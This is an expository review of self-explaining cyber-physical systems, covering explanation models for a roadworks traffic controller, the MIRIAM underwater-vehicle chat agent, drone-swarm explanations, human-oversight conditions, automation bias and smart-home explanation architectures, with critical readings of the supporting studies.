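| Refuse entry if another vehicle has priority | The priority list is not empty and c1 is not on it: true | Requests a refusal and forbids permission |
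| Give emergency vehicles priority | c1 is an emergency vehicle: false | None |

When c1's sensor detects the obstacle, the first rule makes the car register, which activates the other rules. The default rule requests permission, but both refusal rules apply and forbid it. The controller therefore sends c1 a refusal, and this ends the default rule.

The Analyse phase is very simple in this example because the designers decided in advance that only a refusal to a car in L1 needs an explanation. The Build phase then collects the sentences attached to the two rules that requested the refusal. The reasons they give are that other cars are passing in the opposite direction and that a priority vehicle has registered. The Explain phase joins the two sentences with "and", so the driver reads both reasons in a single sentence.

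She needs to know both reasons. If the display mentioned only the oncoming car, she would expect to move as soon as it had passed and be puzzled again when she still had to wait. A simple counterfactual explanation such as "You could go if no car were coming" would mislead her in the same way. It is false because the emergency vehicle would still hold her up.

She may then ask why that vehicle has priority. To answer, the software searches the stored history for the event that made the priority rule's condition true. The priority list was empty until c3 registered, when the fifth rule added c3 because it is an emergency vehicle. The software gives that as the reason. If she asked why emergency vehicles have priority, the history would not contain the answer, since the rule is the last step in the chain. The designers would have to link the rule to the requirement behind it, which Blumreiter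 and colleagues mention as an option.

The driver could also ask when she will be allowed to pass. The software could answer by running the rules forwards from the current state, though this is still only a suggestion. Blumreiter and colleagues also leave open how to explain why something did not happen. The example avoids this problem because the controller sends an explicit refusal, which is an event whose causes the software can trace. If the controller sent nothing until the road was clear, there would be no such event.

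### The engineer's version

The same history would support an answer for an engineer, though Blumreiter and colleagues do not write one out. It might read: "The controller sent a refusal to c1 after c1 registered. Two rules requested it. The first applied because c1 was in L1 and the list of cars passing from L2 contained c2. The second applied because the priority list contained c3 and not c1. Both rules forbade permission, which ended the default rule."

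The extra detail matters when the system has a fault. Suppose c2 left the narrow section a minute ago, but the controller failed to remove it from its list. The driver would still read, wrongly, that other cars are passing, and could conclude only that the system is unreliable. The engineer would see that c2 is still on the list and know where to look for the bug.

### Where the explanation model comes from

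Engineers can write the rules and the sentences attached to them by hand, as in the roadworks example, or draw up a simpler tree of possible causes, which a later section on underwater vehicles describes. Both methods require detailed knowledge of the system, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse existing models.

In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, Schwammberger and Klös (2022), two of the designers of MAB-EX, start from timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. Each transition has conditions that must hold and actions that follow. They treat each action as something to explain and the conditions before it as its possible reasons. Their example is a car turning at a junction. The car broadcasts a priority, which rises the longer it waits, and may enter only if it has the highest priority and its path is clear.

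The first version of the extracted model covers every action, including updates to internal counters. For a passenger, Schwammberger and Klös remove the counters, the radio broadcasts, and the steps that prepare and finish the turn, which leaves only starting the turn and aborting it. An engineer's version might keep the internal variables. Someone then has to annotate the model with meaning that the automaton lacks. One condition for aborting is *p_c ≥ p_E + s*, where *p_E* is the car's own priority, *p_c* is another car's, and *s* is a fixed margin. For the passenger, this becomes the traffic rule that emergency vehicles have right of way. But a car's priority also rises as it waits, so this translation is correct only if no ordinary car can reach the margin by waiting, which the person who writes the annotation has to check.

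In 2024 Michael, Schwammberger and Wortmann, in *Explaining Cyber-Physical System Behavior with Digital Twins*, proposed a broader source of explanations, the digital twin. This is software that receives data from a physical machine, models it and sends commands back. A twin often contains several models, so their method extracts an explanation model from each of three: a description of the system, a description of its work processes, and a set of cases for solving problems. A case has the form "if this pattern, then these actions, with this expected result". For example, if fuel is low for the planned trip, the twin limits the car's speed, and the expected result is a longer range. The method merges any duplicates among the three explanation models, such as two statements that the car stops when its battery overheats.

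The twin then uses the merged model to select actions at run time. It records the path through the model that led to each one, and this path becomes the explanation. Domain experts can also add or correct cases as the machine ages. For example, an old car uses more fuel than its designers assumed, so an explanation based on the original figures would gradually become wrong.

The newest proposal, *Behavior-Driven Explainability* by Dominik and Drechsler, turns software tests into explanations. Developers often describe the behaviour they want in scenarios of the form "*Given* a starting situation, *When* something happens, *Then* a certain result follows", which a tool can run as tests. To explain a result, the method finds the scenarios with that result in their *Then* part, selects those whose *Given* and *When* parts best match what happened, and rewrites them as an answer.

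Dominik and Drechsler worked through the method on a virtual prototype of a RISC-V processor. This processor can store a four-byte number only at an address divisible by four. Their program ran without errors at addresses 0, 12 and 24 but failed at 34. The explanation is that 34 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The method can add the counterfactual that address 24 causes no error, and advise using only addresses divisible by four.

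Tests have a practical advantage as a source because developers already have a reason to maintain them. If the software changes and a scenario no longer holds, the test fails and somebody notices. However, the method could give the driver at the roadworks an incomplete answer, because it keeps only the scenarios that best match the situation. If the oncoming-car scenario shared more details with her situation than the priority scenario did, the method would omit the emergency vehicle.

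### Recording causes as they occur

All these models reconstruct the causes of an action from the outside. A machine can instead record each cause as it acts. Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues proposed a layer that does this in *Towards Self-Explaining Digital Systems*, a year before MAB-EX. They noted that engineers usually build a model of a system during design and discard it when the system goes into service. Their layer keeps a simplified copy of the model, observes the system's events, links each one to its causes and stores the resulting chains for users to consult. Its descriptions are deliberately coarse. It might record that a motor is turning forward at high speed instead of storing every signal that drives the motor.

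The layer would hold explanations at several levels. A user would get the inputs and visible conditions that triggered an action. A designer could also ask which requirement called for it, which modules contributed, or which path the program took. The main constraint is memory. When memory runs short, the layer deletes the older part of a chain and keeps only the state that resulted. At the roadworks, it might keep the fact that c3 is on the priority list but lose the event that put it there, so it could answer the driver's first question but not her second.

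In a follow-up, *Self-Explaining Digital Systems*, Fey and Drechsler built such a layer into the hardware design of a small robot's controller. With a strong battery, the robot moves towards noise. Otherwise it moves towards light, at half speed if the battery is low. A collision button overrides these rules and turns the robot away from the obstacle. Each module of the controller outputs its result and the causes of it. A small memory stores the causes, and the next module refers to them by address. If the robot turns left towards a lamp on a half-empty battery, the chain of causes leads back to the light reading, the battery reading and the rule about light.

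Fey and Drechsler call a system self-explaining only if every output a user can observe has such a chain, and every chain ends in inputs or requirements. Designers can check this before the system goes into service. Because the causes come from the modules that act, this approach is less likely than an added model to stop matching the software. But it requires changes to every module, so it does not suit a machine that is already in use. Its explanations can also be unfaithful, because the designers decide in advance which causes belong to which action and can get this wrong.

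### Explanation as a change of belief

None of this defines when an answer has succeeded. Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022), in *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems*, offer a formal account, which *Behavior-Driven Explainability* restates. The addressee, A, has a model of how the system behaves, *M_A*, and beliefs about the current situation, *B_A*. She observes something, T, that she cannot derive from them. An explanation, X, is information that fills the gap:

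*M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T*

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". Once the addressee adds X to her beliefs, T follows from what she knows. The explainer works out X from its own model and beliefs.

For the driver at the roadworks, T is "I must wait." Her model contains two rules: a car must wait if another is coming through the narrow section, and a car must wait for an emergency vehicle. She believes that her lane is open and that she can see nobody coming. Neither rule applies, so T does not follow. If X is "a car is coming through", the first rule applies and T follows.

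The account also explains her second question. She has a rule about emergency vehicles but may have none about "priority vehicles", so she can conclude nothing from the second half of the display's sentence. The follow-up answer, that the priority vehicle is an emergency vehicle, lets her apply the rule she has. The engineer already knows the controller's rules, so the engineer's X consists only of the values in the controller's lists.

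Simply adding X to the driver's beliefs fails if she firmly believes that the narrow section is empty. Adding "a car is coming through" would make her beliefs contradictory, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including both that she must wait and that she need not. For such cases the account uses a different operation, written ⊕, which replaces the mistaken belief with X. It calls the result a counterfactual explanation, which is confusing because X contradicts what the driver believed, not what happened.

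The formula has two weaknesses. First, it does not require X to be true. A false explanation such as "The road has collapsed" would also let the driver conclude that she must wait. Whether the explanation is true therefore depends on the explainer's own model and beliefs, and the Cruise car's belief about a side impact was wrong. Second, when there are several causes, an explanation can satisfy the formula by giving only one of them. The oncoming car alone entails T, so the system does not have to mention the emergency vehicle.

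A related method, described in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026), avoids the second problem. It finds which facts would have to be dropped for the expected behaviour to become possible. In one example, a wind park orders a turbine to operate normally, but the turbine adjusts its blades because the wind speed is above a threshold. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, finds that the order conflicts with the turbine's conditions. The algorithm then removes conflicting conditions one at a time until the conflict disappears. The removed conditions form the explanation, which in this case is the high wind.

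At the roadworks, the driver expected to drive on. Removing only the oncoming car would leave the conflict in place, so the algorithm would also have to remove the emergency vehicle. The explanation would then contain both, which is the better answer for her.

Alkhiyami and colleagues also timed the solver, which took 0.22 seconds for a turbine model with 10 states but 71.52 seconds for one with 31. Adding machines increased the time much less, from 0.07 seconds for one vehicle to 0.60 seconds for ten in a traffic example. They consider it infeasible to solve these problems in real time and plan to store explanations in advance for problems they expect. A driver would then get a quick answer only if somebody had foreseen her situation.

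### Surprises, drift and cost

An explanation model can explain a failure that its designers did not foresee. This matters because both the Boeing and the Cruise accidents involved situations that the designers had not taken seriously. MCAS followed its rules when it pushed the nose down. A model with only those rules could have produced the explanation that MCAS was acting because the left sensor showed a high angle, even if nobody had ever imagined a faulty sensor. MAB-EX works less well for behaviour that no rule in its model covers, such as the emergency manoeuvre in extreme weather, where the learning component can help only later passengers.

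The Analyse phase also has to detect unusual behaviour. In *Anomaly Detection and Classification to enable Self-Explainability of Autonomous Systems*, Ziesche, Klös and Glesner present a method that does this and sorts the behaviour into classes with similar causes. Akbari and Drechsler (2026), in *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems*, report that the method was accurate in simulated driving but needs large amounts of labelled data, whereas most data from such machines is unlabelled.

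A model that no longer matches the machine is more dangerous than an incomplete one. Suppose an update makes the roadworks controller hold back a car when others have waited longer, but nobody updates the explanation model. If the narrow section is empty, the model contains no reason for the refusal, so the gap is obvious. If another car is coming through, the driver gets that car as the reason. This answer omits the new rule but is plausible, so nobody has cause to suspect it. Schwammberger and Klös acknowledge that they assume the system model covers every possible behaviour and describes it accurately. They suggest that a wrong explanation could help engineers find errors in the model, but this works only if someone recognises that the explanation is wrong.

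The best protection is to use one set of rules for both the explanation and the behaviour. Blumreiter and colleagues mention that the scenario rules for the roadworks could serve as the controller's final code. This is realistic for a new controller that makes simple discrete decisions, but much less so for an existing machine or one that relies on continuous mathematics or a neural network. Michael and colleagues say that deriving explanations from such models is still being researched.

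Reusing models reduces the work of producing explanations, but an expert still has to translate variables into language that passengers understand, and do so again when the system changes. Running the explainer also takes computing power, which Michael and colleagues expect to be a problem on small devices.

The evidence that the design works is thin. Blumreiter and colleagues only sketched the roadworks system. Schwammberger and Klös had not implemented the extraction from timed automata when they published it, and they left the techniques for updating models at run time to future work. In a bachelor's thesis, *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*, Leue (2025) still found the framework "defined fairly coarse". Leue collected 77 requirements from the literature and derived 21 more from the needs of users of a transport management system. The requirements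 that MAB-EX explicitly included did not cover everything the users needed. The robot controller, the processor prototype and the turbine solver are more concrete, but they are small examples that test whether a method can produce an explanation, not whether the explanation helps anyone. Akbari and Drechsler note that nobody has yet compared the methods by speed, length of explanation and users' trust.

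### Explaining from old data

Engineers who cannot access a machine's internal workings can try to explain its behaviour from records of what it has done. Jha (2021), in *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems*, found no cyber-physical system that could explain itself and discussed using such records as an alternative. Methods such as LIME and SHAP can work on historical data without changing how the machine is built. According to Jha, however, they tend to ignore the machine's surroundings and represent behaviour over time poorly, often as coloured highlights on a graph.

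Other methods learn rules that are easier to read. Akbari and Drechsler describe a study of a forklift with a laser-based positioning system, in which researchers grouped the results and trained a decision tree to show which conditions and settings influenced them. The tree consistently identified the influential factors, but the data set was small and covered few conditions.

At the roadworks, a learned explainer might have a record of thousands of stops, with the positions of all the cars in view. It would soon learn that cars wait when another car is coming through. Stops for the emergency vehicle would be much harder to learn, because it appears rarely and cars stop before it comes into view. Unless the records included the radio messages, the explainer would find no apparent cause for these stops, or would attribute them to something that happened to be present, such as rain.

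An important advantage of learned explainers is that they describe what the machine did, so they can reveal changes that a model written at design time would miss, such as the rising fuel consumption of an old car. The controller's own rules and lists are still the better source for a driver who wants to know why she is waiting. Historical data would be more useful to an engineer who suspects that the controller no longer follows its rules, because she could compare its recorded decisions with the decisions its rules should produce.

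## Remote operators: underwater vehicles and drones that answer questions

A remote robot typically appears to its operator as a moving dot on a screen, as Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) note in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*. At Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where they work, researchers and the software company SeeByte built MIRIAM, a conversational agent for people who supervise autonomous underwater vehicles. These vehicles survey the seabed around oil and gas platforms or take a second look at suspected mines. MIRIAM runs beside SeeByte's chart display and answers typed or spoken questions about where a vehicle is, how far it has got and why it is behaving as it is.

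The operator sees so little because radio waves fade quickly in water and a submerged vehicle has to send its data as sound instead. For a trial described in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018) used modems with a maximum range of 3.5 kilometres and a top speed of 13.9 kilobits a second. That is far too slow for useful live video, and underwater links often drop out.

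Nobody can steer a vehicle over such a link, so the vehicle has to make its own decisions. The operator gives SeeByte's control software, Neptune, a set of objectives, and Neptune plans a provisional route. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, explain that a vehicle may depart from this route at any time, for instance if the current changes or its sensors find something new. The operator then sees the vehicle leave the predicted track on her screen and cannot tell a sensible change of plan from a fault. If she guesses wrong, she may abort an expensive mission unnecessarily.

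### The expert's tree

*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Heriot-Watt group built its explanation model from an expert's commentary, without inspecting the vehicle's software. The expert watched videos of missions on the chart display and said aloud why the vehicle acted as it did. The researchers turned this commentary into a tree, which they call a model of autonomy.

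Blumreiter and colleagues describe it as a modified fault tree. Engineers use fault trees to trace a failure back to its possible causes, and this tree does the same for ordinary behaviour. The top node is something the operator can observe, such as the vehicle rising. The nodes below it give possible reasons in increasing detail. Each node has a sentence for the operator and a condition that the software can check against the vehicle's data.

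When the operator asks a question, MIRIAM identifies which vehicle and which behaviour she means. It then checks the conditions in the tree against the mission's current status and history, which it keeps in a database and updates whenever data arrive. It rates its confidence in each remaining reason as high (above 80 per cent), medium (40 to 80) or low (below 40). Finally, it fills in a sentence template. The customers, who include the military, preferred templates because they did not want the wording to vary.

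### Why is the vehicle spiralling up?

Suppose the operator sees the vehicle begin to rise in a spiral. It may be surfacing to correct its position estimate, because GPS signals do not reach a submerged vehicle. It may also be climbing to the safe depth at which it travels between objectives. The two manoeuvres look the same at first. The example below combines the answers the Heriot-Watt researchers gave to the question of why the vehicle is rising.

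| Level | Reason in the tree | Confidence at first | Confidence after arrival at the survey area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vehicle is doing a GPS fix | Medium | High |
| 2 | It does the fix at the start of the survey to improve the data | Medium | High |
| 1 | The vehicle is moving to its safe depth | Medium | No longer offered |
| 2 | The safe depth is 5 metres | Medium | No longer offered |

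The condition on the GPS node might be that a survey comes next in the plan, and the condition on the other node might be that the vehicle is deeper than 5 metres and still in transit. Both hold when the operator first asks, so MIRIAM lists both reasons. When she asks again after the vehicle reports reaching the survey area, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. If she asks why the vehicle needs a fix, MIRIAM goes down one level and answers that a fix at the start of the survey improves the data.

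The tree can also handle some questions about things that did not happen, which the roadworks example left open. In another sample exchange, the operator asks why the vehicle has not done a GPS fix for some time. MIRIAM replies that the vehicle is not allowed to do fixes on its way to the next objective. MIRIAM can give this answer because the expert mentioned the restriction.

The method suits any control software, including a neural network, because it needs only the vehicle's data. But the tree contains an expert's account of why vehicles act as they do, which may differ from what happened inside this one. If a faulty depth sensor made the vehicle rise just before a survey, the conditions for a GPS fix could still hold, and MIRIAM would give the fix as the reason. "High confidence" therefore means the situation fits the expert's account. Blumreiter and colleagues add that somebody has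 to foresee each event and each reason for it, so the tree is least useful for the surprises that worry operators most.

Later projects tried to tie the tree more closely to the vehicle. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) replaces the expert with knowledge distillation, which builds a decision tree that reproduces the choices the control software has made. This tree is still an approximation, but of the software rather than an expert's opinion. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023) returns to an expert interview, then checks the tree against simulated missions. It also lets the operator ask counterfactual questions about how the vehicle would react if its internal state changed.

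Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues tried MIRIAM with a real vehicle in a Scottish sea loch, on six days over about six weeks. A small surface craft picked up the acoustic messages and relayed them by Wi-Fi, so an operator in a control room ashore could question a vehicle that another team had launched from a boat. The trials exposed two mistaken assumptions made in development: that vehicles would always be available on Wi-Fi, as they were in the simulator, and that the real vehicle would format its messages the same way. The different format disrupted the GPS position that MIRIAM reported, though the mission plan came through correctly. If an explainer has the wrong position for the vehicle, it can also check its conditions wrongly, even if its tree is good.

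### Many short reasons

The group's main user study, *Explainable Autonomy* by Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), compared three styles of answer that varied in completeness and soundness. Completeness meant how many of the possible reasons MIRIAM gave. Soundness meant how detailed the answer was. A "low soundness" answer came from the top level of the tree and a "high soundness" answer from the bottom. Ordinarily a sound explanation is a true one, and in *Explain Yourself* the group had used the word for giving only statements with very high confidence. Because soundness here meant detail, the study did not test how operators cope with false explanations.

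The 21 participants all worked on software for underwater vehicles, some of them as operators. The researchers split them into three groups of seven and showed everyone videos of the same three simulated missions, but each group saw different answers in the chat window. After each video, the participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanations had increased their understanding of how the vehicles work and what they were doing. At the end, they filled in a questionnaire about trust.

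| Style of answer | How vehicles work | What they were doing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 77% |
| Most likely reason only, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68% |
| All reasons, briefly | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72% |

Brief answers that listed every reason scored significantly higher than the other two styles on the two questions about understanding. The differences in trust were not significant.

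When data arrive late, giving a single reason can make MIRIAM seem inconsistent. In one of the videos, the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second, and only participants who had seen the full list knew about the other possibility. Detail probably added little because these experts already knew why a vehicle needs a GPS fix. An earlier study of song recommendations, on which this one was modelled, found that the longest and most detailed explanations worked best, but its participants needed no special knowledge. Novice operators might be more like those listeners than like the experts. Even among the experts, the group that got one detailed reason gave rising scores for understanding how the vehicles work and finished with the highest, so that style may suit training better than a live mission.

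These results are weaker evidence for MIRIAM than they look. Every participant saw explanations, so the study can rank the three styles but cannot show that any of them is better than no explanation. Participants also rated their own understanding and were not asked to predict what a vehicle would do next. The size of the test statistics suggests that the analysis counted each person's three ratings as separate observations, which would make the differences look more certain than a sample of 21 people can justify. Blumreiter and colleagues cite the study as showing that the explanations improved operators' mental models. The 2020 description by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, that the explanations "marginally improved" them, fits the evidence better.

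*Keep Me in the Loop* used a better measure. The researchers interrupted 16 people during a simulated mission and asked them factual questions about it to test their situation awareness, or knowledge of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They concluded that the chat interface helps operators maintain this awareness. But all 16 used the chat and the chart together, with no chart-only group for comparison, and all were employees who had helped to develop the original display.

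People without such experience took part in a later study of robots that failed to finish an inspection. Robb, Liu and Hastie found in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* that explanations that included the mission's history could, under some conditions, raise trust and help people keep an accurate mental model.

### Four drones at once

MIRIAM mostly waits for a question, though it also announces events such as a low battery. A drone search moves too fast for an operator to rely on asking questions. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), of the University of Notre Dame, designed an interface that displays explanations unprompted to a person watching four small drones search for a missing person. A drone might report that it has detected mist and is flying lower and slower to see better, or that it has found a person and is tracking them. Their paper, *Explaining Autonomous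 Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tests how much of this information people can use.

The first version showed too much. Of 26 students who reviewed recordings, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then put a few words about the event and the drone's response next to each drone on the map. They showed the larger explanation box, with images from the drone's camera, only for decisions in which the drone's confidence was low.

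They tested this version on 78 online workers, who each watched one of five 90-second videos, and on seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. Two of the videos had a pair of simultaneous events, one of them a false report. Among the online workers, 64 per cent understood both events with the short explanations and 48 per cent with the detailed ones. Only about 16 workers watched each video on average, so the gap amounts to a few people. The short explanations did not make the job feel easier, since the median workload score was 86 with them and 84.5 with the detailed ones. Having two events at once and having to look back and forth between the map and the video increased the workload.

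On average, participants could correctly report four details about the drones and their surroundings, regardless of how many events occurred. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting explanations to four pieces of information and prioritizing actions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission. Four is a rough figure, since participants watched recorded videos and could not control the drones, but the advice to be brief agrees with the underwater study. One video also showed the value of a clear request. When a drone could not return to base, it displayed a blinking symbol and a message that it needed human control, and six of the seven experienced participants noticed and said they would have taken over.

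*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, also treats attention as the scarce resource. It describes fan-out, an estimate of how many drones one person can control. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone can stay active divided by the time the operator has to spend on it. If a drone stays active for ten minutes for every minute of attention, one person can manage about ten. An explanation that takes another minute to read cuts that to about five, unless it saves the operator at least a minute of working out what is wrong.

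Explanations also have to share the screen with everything else the operator has to look at. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), people monitored self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft for hazards. They rated their own situation awareness higher when they got cues they could feel, with or without visual cues, than when they got only visual ones, and their workload did not increase. The study did not test explanations, but it suggests that a vibration could direct the operator to the right drone and leave the screen free for the explanation.

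### What an operator needs besides a reason

All these studies are about what the operator knows. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that knowledge is only one of four conditions she must meet. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets all four.

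| Condition | What it requires | How an operator can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects | The stop button does not work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | She does not know what state the system is in |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it through | Watching a fleet is so dull that her mind wanders |
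| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce the risk | She would rather not have to justify an override |

Explanations help with epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list the factors that usually help or hinder each condition, and in their list a system's understandability improves only epistemic access. A stop button or a manual mode provides causal power. Time pressure can reduce both, because the operator may have too little time to understand a warning or press the button. The list is based on the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, but it fits the accidents in the earlier section. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 had the cutout switches but did not recognise that they needed them. Cruise's remote assistants had the knowledge but connected too late to stop the car from moving off.

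An explanation can help operators use the control they already have by naming the action to take, as a message about the cutout switches would have done, but it cannot give them control that the designers left out. In the sea trials, the operator could ask MIRIAM anything about the mission but could not give it an order. To abort the mission, she had to use the separate chart display. Her command then travelled over the same slow acoustic link that delayed the vehicle's data, so it could arrive late even if she understood the situation perfectly.

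Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for what she oversees. If they are right, excellent explanations without working controls do not make an operator morally responsible for an accident, even if she is officially in charge. Critics of human oversight suspect that companies and governments use it to legitimise flawed systems, and they could use a record of the machine's explanations in the same way.

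*Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on intelligent support for overseers, suggests that people notice when they lack power. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to a drone crash than participants who had a choice. They also felt less knowledgeable, so the conditions may be less separate in practice than they appear in the table. If operators stop trying to understand a machine they cannot influence, better explanations will not help them.

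Attention and motivation depend largely on the job itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks, autonomy and a sense that their contribution matters. A vehicle that answers questions might make supervision less dull, but the operator studies above were all too short to show whether it does.

### Accepting the wrong explanation

Explanations can also mislead people. In one of the drone videos, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and reported that it was tracking someone. The online workers correctly answered only 23 per cent of the questions about this mission, compared with 62.5 per cent for a mission in which a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted that a person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations worsened automation bias, the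 tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. They cite earlier psychological research in which explanations increased people's trust in a system whether or not the system was correct.

The experiment cannot establish that conclusion, because every version of the interface had explanations. People might have believed the drone just as readily if it had started tracking without an explanation. They may also have been unable to see the mistake. Participants complained 15 times that objects in the videos were hard to recognise, and ten of those complaints were about this video. The study does show that an explanation did not protect most people, including most of those with drone experience, from an error.

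*Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface* found a similar problem in a setting closer to MIRIAM's. Participants reported information in their own words, and a conversational agent translated each report into a formal language and asked them to confirm the result. The agent was right 92 per cent of the time, and some users approved translations that were wrong. The paper attributes this to users having grown used to the agent being right. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to attend to other things when a system is reliable, so people are less likely to catch an explainer's mistakes the more reliable it usually is.

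One remedy is to give the operator evidence along with the reason. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend that a drone with low confidence in its decision should prompt the operator to inspect the video and judge for herself. They expect this to work better than showing a confidence score, but have not tested it. The operator also needs time to look. More than 80 per cent of the online workers checked the video, or said they wanted to, when a single event occurred, but only about 20 per cent looked at both drones' videos when two events occurred together.

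Underwater operators have no live video to check, so MIRIAM has to show its uncertainty by listing alternative reasons and attaching confidence levels. Informal feedback from users suggested that words such as "likely" might reduce their confidence in the system, and Chiyah Garcia and colleagues thought such wording might be unsuitable in critical situations. That conclusion seems wrong. An operator is right to trust a medium-confidence answer a little less, and hiding the uncertainty would encourage the kind of acceptance seen in the drone study.

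Sterz and colleagues discuss two remedies that do not depend on the explanation. Training that exposes people to a system's errors can help them spot such errors later, although the evidence is inconsistent. Operators can also form their own view before they see the machine's answer, which partly counters the answer's influence but makes people like the system less. A person watching four drones rarely has time for that, but the supervisor of a slow underwater survey often does, and she could decide what she thinks the vehicle is doing before she asks.

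## Several devices at once: the smart home

A bedroom in a smart home can be cold even though every device is working correctly. For example, the window sensor may have detected an open window, which triggered an energy-saving rule, and the radiator followed the rule's command. None of the three has enough information on its own to explain the cold room. Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Decentralized Explanatory System for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* that residents still expect one coherent explanation, as if a single agent ran the house.

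The group, from the French electricity company EDF and the engineering school Télécom Paris, divides explanation the same way the house divides control. Each device or controller gets a local component that can explain only that device. A central component, called the Spotlight, combines the partial explanations into one.

### Tracing a cold room

*A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes* (Houzé, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version of the design that deals with three difficulties. Devices record different things in different formats. Residents add, remove and update devices while the system is running. The meanings of words also change. For example, a temperature that counts as cold in July may be normal in January.

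Each local component therefore translates its device's data into shared terms, which are either predicates (true-or-false statements such as "the bedroom is cold") or events (such as "the window opened at 14:10"). The Spotlight works only with these terms, so it does not need to interpret valve positions or voltages. When a resident installs a new device, its component can join the others while the system is running.

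Suppose a resident asks in January why her bedroom is cold. The invented values below show how the Spotlight could find the answer.

| Component | Data from its device | Report to the Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 15.8°C, below the threshold for January | The bedroom is cold, which can happen when the heating is off. |
| Radiator | Valve closed after a command at 14:12 | The heating is off because the controller switched it off. |
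| Controller | Energy-saving rule fired at 14:12 | The rule switches off the heating in a room with an open window. |
| Window sensor | Contact open since 14:10 | The window is open, and no device opened it. |

The Spotlight starts with the thermometer and follows each reported cause to the component responsible for it. It stops at the window because no component can report an earlier cause. The resident then reads: "The bedroom is cold because the heating is off. The energy-saving rule switched it off when someone opened the window at 14:10."

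This answer is true but leaves out the cold air coming through the window. No message passes between the window and the thermometer, so the Spotlight can include this cause only if a component has a model of how air cools a room. If the answer omits this cause, the resident might override the rule and heat the room with the window open.

Houzé and colleagues tested the design on a physical model of a house fitted with sensors from GrovePi, a kit popular with hobbyists. The design handled several realistic scenarios involving the three difficulties. *SmartEx* (2024), which presents a rival framework from the University of Cologne, argues that the architecture deals only with simple rule-based systems. If a thermostat learned the family's habits with a neural network, someone would have to build a local component that could explain the network, though the modular design has room for one.

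### Guessing what the user expected

The resident may have had a more specific question, such as why the heating was off rather than on at its usual time. To answer this kind of contrastive question, the software has to work out which outcome she expected. In a rule-based house the candidates are limited, because the expected action usually belongs to a different rule from the one that fired.

In *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024) use this to guess the expected outcome. Their software is a plugin for SmartEx, which works with the home-automation program Home Assistant. A user asks about a device by scanning a tag attached to it or filling in a form.

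The plugin distinguishes between a device that did something unexpected, one that did nothing, and one that failed because of an error. After an error, the plugin assumes the user expected the last rule that fired before it. In the other two situations, it ranks the rules that could have produced a different result. A rule ranks higher if the user wrote it, if it fires often, and if the system has explained it to her before.

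If the device did something unexpected, the plugin also compares the conditions of each candidate with those of the rule that fired. It divides the number of conditions they share by the number of distinct conditions across both rules. For example, one rule turns on a fan if a room is above 25°C and occupied. Another turns on the air conditioning under the same conditions, but only in summer. They share two of three conditions, so their similarity is 2/3. Someone who expected the fan may have overlooked the season.

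Herbold and colleagues tried the plugin in an office laboratory. In their first test, a light outside a meeting room is orange because a few people are still inside. Alice sees the others in the corridor, assumes the meeting is over and asks why the light is not green. Three rules could have given the light a different state.

| Rule | Light | Similarity | Alice wrote it | Times fired | Times explained | Score |
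|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting room not occupied | Green | 0.333 | Yes | 65 | 3 | 0.830 |
| Closing time | Off | 0 | Yes | 90 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Rain at lunch | Blue | 0 | No | 4 | 4 | 0.356 |

The scores come from TOPSIS, a standard method for ranking options by several criteria. It scales the columns to make them comparable, then constructs an imaginary best rule from the highest value in each column and an imaginary worst rule from the lowest. If *d_b* is a rule's distance from the best and *d_w* its distance from the worst, its score is

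*s = d_w / (d_w + d_b)*

For the green-light rule, *d_w* is 0.368 and *d_b* is 0.075, which gives a score of about 0.83. The plugin therefore assumes Alice expected green. It puts the two outcomes and the conditions of the rule that fired into a sentence template, and a language model corrects the grammar. Alice learns that the light is orange instead of green because the system detected people in the room.

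The plugin identified the outcome the researchers had in mind in all four tests. This is weak evidence that it can infer what real people expect, because no users took part and the researchers wrote the expectations themselves. They also used what they call "random assumptions" for the number of times rules had fired or been explained.

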